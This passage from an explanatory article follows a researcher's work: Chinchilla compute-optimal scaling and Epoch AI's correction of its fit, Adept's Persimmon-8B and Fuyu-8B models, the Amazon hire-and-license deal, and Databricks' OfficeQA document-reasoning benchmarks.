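| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
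| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Elsen also co-wrote *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), which studied networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. A routed layer holds several versions of its weights, called experts, and a router picks one for each token, so extra experts enlarge the model with almost no extra computation. Each expert is an ordinary dense block of weights, which avoids the scattered data that slows irregular sparse networks. The team trained 168 models with up to 512 experts and compared three ways of choosing the expert: a learned router that keeps the experts equally busy, a fixed rule based on the token's number in the vocabulary, and reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to good predictions. Routing lowered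 the loss at every size tested, but by less as the underlying model grew. According to their fitted formula, the benefit would disappear at 937 billion parameters for the balanced router and at about 85 billion for the other two. These limits apply only to models trained on 130 billion tokens, the amount the team used for every model regardless of size.

### Over 400 training runs

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that large models of the time had been trained on far too little text. They were looking for the compute-optimal model, whose size and amount of training data give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

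They traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers normally schedule this rate to shrink over the run, and a model reaches its lowest loss only near the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. A run planned to be short would have ended with a lower loss, so their method made training on less data look worse than it is. This distorted the shortest runs most, which contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data. Many of their models were also small, with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

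Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and matched the schedule to the length of each run. To count the compute, they needed a link between the number of parameters *N*, the number of tokens *D* and the number of FLOPs *C*. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Computing the gradient takes about twice as much work again, so the total is close to six FLOPs per parameter per token:

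$$C \approx 6ND$$

They then estimated the best size in three ways.

1. They fixed the model size and varied the amount of text. Each model had four runs, the longest 16 times as long as the shortest. For 1,500 levels of compute, the team looked up which run had reached the lowest loss by that point.
2. They fixed the compute and varied the model size, at nine levels from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs. The lowest level is enough for a model with 100 million parameters to read 10 billion tokens, or for one with a billion parameters to read a billion. Plotted against model size, the losses at each level form a valley. The team fitted a parabola to it and took the lowest point as the best size.
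3. They fitted a single formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs.

Each method gives two exponents, *a* and *b*, where the best model size grows as *C*<sup>*a*</sup> and the best number of tokens as *C*<sup>*b*</sup>.

| Method | *a* (parameters) | *b* (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed model sizes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2. Fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 3. Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
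| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With both exponents at 0.5, four times the compute should go to a model twice as large, trained on twice as many tokens. The second method gave similar exponents for model size on two other data sets, 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code. The team also used 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs to train each of two models, one with 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, and one with 4.74 billion, close to the size that Kaplan and colleagues would have chosen. The smaller model finished with a lower loss.

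### The loss formula

The third method assumes that the loss has three parts:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, the loss of a model that gives the right token a probability of about 18% each time. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The team estimated *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* from the runs.

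To find the best size for a given compute, replace *D* with *C*/6*N*:

$$L(N)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As *N* grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a larger model can afford fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by *N* gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

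At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for *N* and *D* gives

$$N_{\text{opt}}=G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If *α* and *β* are equal, both exponents are one half, so model size and data should grow in the same proportion and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every level of compute. Under the first method, that ratio is about 20. A model of Gopher's size should therefore have been trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, almost 20 times as many as Gopher was. A trillion-parameter model would need 21.2 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute.

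### Gopher against Chinchilla

For Gopher's compute, the three methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6*ND* rule gives the training compute of each model:

$$C_{\text{Gopher}}\approx 6\times(2.8\times10^{11})\times(3\times10^{11})=5.04\times10^{23}$$

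$$C_{\text{Chinchilla}}\approx 6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.4\times10^{12})=5.88\times10^{23}$$

By this rule, Chinchilla took 17% more computation than Gopher, but the rule is approximate. The team used an estimate of 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for Gopher in its planning and treated the two models' budgets as equal. A more careful count for Gopher gave 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Each model took roughly 50,000 times as much computation as Baidu's speech recognizer.

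The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on several tests.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 29.5 | 43.6 |
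| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2 | 80.8 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average score was above the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. It used about a quarter as much computation as Gopher to produce each token.

Some of the gap between the two models probably comes from changes to the training method, not just from size and data. Chinchilla used a newer version of the training algorithm and the 32-bit copy of its weights, and these changes lowered the loss in a trial with a smaller model. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, so some of the test material was more likely to be in its training data, and the team put less weight on tests of plain text prediction for that reason. The smaller experiment at 10<sup>21</sup>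 FLOPs is cleaner evidence for the rule. Chinchilla is evidence that the rule still works at a large scale, though Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large runs to compare.

### An error in the third method

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI tried to reproduce the third method. They did not have the original results, so they recovered 245 of them from a chart in the original paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five outliers, models trained on very little text for their size, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

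The published formula fit these data poorly, mostly because of rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues had printed *β* as 0.28, while a comment in the paper's source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the formula's third term about 13% larger.

The other fault was in the fitting program, which adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps barely improve the fit. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. The same fault produced an implausibly narrow range for the exponent *a*, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

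The next table compares the constants. The last three rows apply the equations for the best *N* and *D* to Chinchilla's 5.88 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs.

| | Original fit, unrounded | Epoch AI fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| *α* | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *β* | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best model size | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
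| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter rather than 20, though the ratio rises with compute. After they published a first version of their analysis, the Chinchilla team confirmed that the program had stopped early, and Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, explained how the averaging had caused it.

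The main conclusion still held, since the corrected fit puts *a* at 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, in line with the other two methods. Chinchilla was close to the right size because the team had chosen the top of its estimated range, which matched the results of those two methods. The error mattered more to researchers who had used the published constants, for example in theories of why scaling laws exist.

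### How developers choose now

The principle that size and data should grow together has held up better than the exact ratio of 20. Besiroglu and colleagues cite one later study that replicated equal growth and another that found a lower best ratio for higher-quality text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original guidance. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

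Researchers are still revising the methods. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabolas of the second method. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different loss formula. On one large set of training runs, the new formula had roughly half the error of Chinchilla's for models within the range of the data, but was only slightly more accurate for predictions farthest outside it.

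In a larger change, many developers no longer aim for the compute-optimal point. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. That budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards, which can exceed the cost of training if enough people use it. Developers therefore often train a small model on far more text than this ratio calls for, spending more on training so that the model is cheaper to run.

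The Epoch AI formula, which predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, illustrates this trade. To reach the same loss, a model with half as many parameters, 35 billion, would need to train on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs, 30% more than Chinchilla. But a model needs about two FLOPs per parameter to produce a token, so the smaller one would use 70 billion FLOPs per token instead of 140 billion. After producing about 2.5 trillion tokens, it would have saved as much compute as its extra training used.

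These numbers are rough, since the formula comes from models with at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The formula also implies that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters, given the same design and the same kind of text, could not match Chinchilla's loss however much text it was trained on.

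## Adept, Amazon and Databricks: models that use software and documents, 2022 to 2026

Elsen left DeepMind to help found Adept, a San Francisco startup that set out to build agents, programs that carry out tasks in other software for a person. Its chief executive, David Luan, had run research and engineering at OpenAI and then led Google's work on large language models. Ashish Vaswani, the chief scientist, and Niki Parmar, the chief technology officer, had been among the Google researchers who invented the Transformer in 2017. The technology news site GeekWire also lists Elsen, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye and Kelsey Szot as co-founders. Vaswani and Parmar later left to start Essential AI.

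Adept launched publicly in early 2022 with $65 million from investors. In *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, Kahn (2022) described a demonstration of a program connected to a database. A user typed requests for the population of every country, then for a bar chart, then for only the six largest countries. When the user complained that the axis was still hard to read, the program tilted the labels. Vaswani said Adept wanted machines "to perform actions for people, not just have conversations with them". In March 2023 the company raised another $350 million, reportedly at a valuation of $1 billion.

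### Persimmon-8B

The clearest record of Elsen's work at Adept is *Releasing Persimmon-8B* (Elsen, Odena and colleagues, 2023), which announced a language model on September 7, 2023, and lists Elsen first of eight authors. It describes the model as an early product of the scaling work behind Adept's planned agents. Adept released the model under a license that allows commercial use.

Persimmon-8B has 9.3 billion parameters, despite its name. A language model uses a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary, both to represent the tokens it reads and to score candidates for the next one. Many models use the same table of vectors for both jobs. Persimmon has two separate tables, so that the GPUs did not have to exchange gradients for a very large shared table over slow connections during training. With 262,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per vector, each table holds about 1.07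 billion parameters. The model only looks up entries in the input table, so running it takes as much computation as running an 8-billion-parameter model with a single table.

Adept trained Persimmon on 737 billion tokens, about three quarters text and one quarter code. That is 79 tokens per parameter, four times the Chinchilla ratio, so this small model was trained past the compute-optimal point. Meta had trained Llama 2, Persimmon's main rival, on nearly three times as much data. Persimmon's training passages were 16,384 tokens long, while other open models had been trained mostly on passages of at most 4,096.

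Elsen and colleagues tested the models by having them write their answers, because people use them that way. In a multiple-choice test, researchers more commonly calculate the probability that a model gives to each option and count the most probable as its answer. The table shows the percentage correct when the prompt included one example.

| Test | MPT 7B Instruct | Llama 2 7B | Persimmon, base | Persimmon, fine-tuned |
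|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.6 | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.2 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 49.1 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 32.5 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 64.0 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 28.8 | 43.8 | 34.5 | 46.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 33.9 | 36.6 | 24.3 | 17.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 18.9 | 20.7 |

Llama 2's programming score comes from Meta's paper, because the model produced no valid code in Adept's test. Adept described its base Persimmon model as comparable to Llama 2, which is generous. Persimmon matches Llama 2 on MMLU and Winogrande and beats it at programming, but trails by 6 to 12 points on the other three tests. All four models did little better than guessing on Winogrande, which offers two options per question. The fine-tuned version of Persimmon led on every test except trivia, where it came last. But Adept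 had trained it to follow instructions and compared it with a version of Llama 2 that had no such training.

Persimmon's design continues Elsen's earlier interest in sparsity. Its layers use a function that replaces negative values with zero and squares the rest, which often leaves over 90% of the outputs at zero. The sparsity is in the data that passes through the network rather than in its weights. The announcement mentions this as an opportunity for faster computation but doesn't report a speedup.

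The other is the code for running the model. As with WaveRNN, reading the weights and launching kernels at every step slow the model down. Developers usually solve this by rewriting the whole model in C++, but then they have to program every later change twice. Adept kept its Python code, borrowed one fast kernel from NVIDIA, and recorded the sequence of kernel launches so that the GPU could replay it for every token. The model then generated about 56 tokens per second on one NVIDIA A100. If each weight takes two bytes, the chip reads about 16 gigabytes per token, or 0.9 terabytes per second, which is a little under half of the A100's peak memory bandwidth.

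Elsen and colleagues said they had added nothing to control toxic output. Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in issue 340 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that their approach to safety was "to skip it entirely and clearly announce this".

### Fuyu-8B

An agent that works with ordinary software also has to read the screen. A little over a month after Persimmon, Adept released Fuyu-8B, a model that takes both images and text. Data Phoenix reported that many such models rely on an image encoder, a separate network trained to convert pictures into a form a language model can use. Developers then train the two networks together on low-resolution images, and sometimes again on sharper ones, which makes the models complicated to train and enlarge.

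Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* describes an ordinary Transformer with no image encoder. Pieces of the image, called patches, enter its first layer directly. For example, if the patches are 30 pixels square, an image 300 pixels wide and 180 high is divided into 60 of them. If the model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, as Persimmon does, each patch becomes one such vector.

1. The program cuts the image into 10 columns and 6 rows, which gives 60 patches.
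2. It writes each patch as a list of numbers. A patch has 900 pixels with three color values each, so the list **p** has 2,700 numbers.
3. It multiplies the list by a matrix **W** that the model learned in training: **x** = **Wp**. The matrix has 4,096 rows and 2,700 columns, so **x** has 4,096 numbers, the same length as the vector for a token of text.
4. It arranges these vectors from left to right and top to bottom, and adds a special marker at the end of each row. The image now occupies 66 positions.
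5. It adds the words of the user's question, whose vectors come from the usual table.
6. The Transformer processes the whole sequence. Each position can draw on those before it, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

The end-of-row marker, which PromptLayer's *fuyu-8b* also describes, shows the model the shape of the image. Without it, 60 patches could be 10 columns of 6 or 6 columns of 10. Fuyu can therefore accept images of any size, since a wider image has longer rows. This is useful for screenshots, because shrinking them to a fixed size can make small text illegible. But large images take up many positions. With patches of the same size, a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would need 2,304 patches and 36 markers, about a seventh of the length of Persimmon's training passages.

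Fuyu-8B's license, unlike Persimmon's, prohibits commercial use. Adept later announced Fuyu-Heavy, a larger version for agents, which the company itself ranked third in the world among models that handle images and text, behind OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Ultra. Adept also reported that Fuyu-Heavy beat the smaller Gemini Pro on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images.

Elsen is also listed as an inventor on two US patents for agents of this kind. Patent Leaderboard, an unofficial index, dates "Multimodal agent for efficient image-text interface automation" (number 12,387,036) to August 12, 2025, and lists eleven co-inventors. "Runtime architecture for interfacing with agents to automate multimodal interface workflows" (12,430,150) followed on September 30, with thirteen co-inventors. Odena, Nye and two of their co-authors on the Persimmon announcement are co-inventors on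 the August patent, so the work almost certainly comes from Adept.

### The Amazon deal

Amazon hired Elsen, Luan, Odena, Nye, Szot and a few other Adept employees in June 2024. It also licensed Adept's technology but did not buy the company, an arrangement known as a hire-and-license deal, though some accounts call the deal an acquisition. According to a memo by Rohit Prasad, the head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) team, the license covered Adept's agent technology, its multimodal models and a few data sets. The license was not exclusive, so Adept could license the same technology to others.

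GeekWire reported that Adept would continue as an independent company under Zach Brock, previously its head of engineering. Adept had employed around 100 people, and Amazon said about 20 would stay. Adept said that building its own large models as well as a product would have required it to keep raising money, which would have taken too much attention away from the product. Microsoft had made a similar arrangement with the startup Inflection shortly before. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, reportedly examined the Adept deal in 2024.

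Elsen stayed at Amazon for four months, according to a February 2026 GeekWire article about Luan's departure. He would have left around the end of October 2024, before Amazon formally established Luan's AGI Lab that December and before the lab released its first agent, Nova Act, in March 2025. After Luan left, Szot was the only one of the five co-founders still at Amazon.

### Databricks and OfficeQA

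The same article gave Elsen's current job as principal research scientist at Databricks. Elsen must have started there between late 2024 and December 2025, when the company published a benchmark that Elsen co-authored. Databricks co-founder Matei Zaharia, who had worked with Elsen and Gale on sparse GPU kernels in 2020, also co-authored the benchmark. The most recent evidence of Elsen's position is two company posts from about July 2026 that list Elsen.

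Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA* presented 246 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, which have been published since 1939 and contain about 89,000 pages of text, tables and charts. The bulletins from before 1996 are scans of paper copies. The questions test what the company calls grounded reasoning, which means finding facts in documents and calculating an answer from them.

One of the easier questions asks how much the United States spent on national defense in the calendar year 1940. An agent has to find the right table and add up the monthly figures, because the yearly totals from earlier years cover fiscal years. A harder one asks for a straight-line fit to the Department of Agriculture's spending from 1990 to 1998 and a prediction for 1999. People took an average of 50 minutes per question in a sample, and spent most of that time looking for the information. The team tried to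 remove questions that a model could answer without the documents, including some surprisingly complex ones whose figures models had memorized.

A program marks the answers. For a correct value *y* and an agent's answer *ŷ*, the error is

$$\text{error}=\left|\frac{\hat{y}-y}{y}\right|\times 100\%$$

The main score allows no error. If the right answer is 543 million, then 543.1 million is wrong, though it is off by only 0.02%. This standard is hard to meet because the Treasury often revises its figures. One agent, asked for the total of certain government debt over five years, used the June 2010 bulletin instead of the revised figures from September. Its answer was off by $21 million, or 0.01%, and was marked wrong.

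In December 2025, models working without the documents answered about 2% of the questions correctly. With the original files, an agent based on GPT-5.1 scored 43.5% and one based on Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.4%, as VentureBeat reported. After Databricks converted the pages to structured text with its own software, the scores rose to 52.8% and 67.8%, respectively.

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the test to the 133 questions that at least one of two earlier agents got wrong. The paper lists Elsen tenth of thirteen authors and does not describe individual contributions. The team tested newer agents under four conditions, giving them either the whole collection or only the pages needed for each question, as original files or converted text. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

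| Agent's model | All documents, original | All documents, converted | Right pages, original | Right pages, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |

Search is only part of the difficulty, since even the best agent missed a third of the questions when it had the right pages in readable form. Most of the remaining mistakes came from rounding too early or using the wrong statistical formula. The agents were still faster and more accurate than the human annotators who tried the questions.

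Converting the documents helped every agent. In a separate comparison, the same agent design averaged 50.4% with Databricks' conversion software, 38.4% with the open-source program Docling and 31.1% with a commercial rival, unstructured.io. Databricks sells its software and ran the tests itself, so an outside test would be stronger evidence of that advantage.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* reported a record 50% for GPT-5.5. The model was probably given the original files, because GPT-5.4 had already scored higher with converted ones.

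By then agents could have become good at Treasury Bulletins without getting better at other documents. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* addressed this with 90 new questions on about 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. AI agents drafted and checked the questions, and people reviewed the final set. The questions require an average of 6.7 documents each, compared with about two in OfficeQA Pro. One of the easiest questions is what John Jay earned as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793. To answer it, the agent must recognize "do." in the ledger as an abbreviation for "ditto". Four leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% with their makers' standard agent software and 52.8% with Genie, Databricks' own agent.

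The company first used these questions in a live contest in June 2026. Eleven university teams spent about two months developing agents on the older benchmark and received the new documents 36 hours before the event. According to Databricks' *Evaluating AI Agents Live at the Grounded Reasoning Cup*, the average team scored about 41%. Stanford won with 63.3%, using Claude Opus 4.8 and over 100 written procedures based on the agent's earlier mistakes. Questions that no team solved made up 18.8% of the total.

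Elsen explained the purpose of OfficeQA to VentureBeat when it came out in December 2025. Elsen said that researchers with a background in science or engineering sometimes create tests that reflect it, which can make the tests "extremely math-heavy". Elsen called mathematics a useful task but not what Databricks' customers were trying to do, and wanted a benchmark on which progress would also mean progress on the customers' problems. Elsen intended OfficeQA "more as an eval and not as a source of raw training data", because an agent tuned too closely to it might not do well elsewhere.
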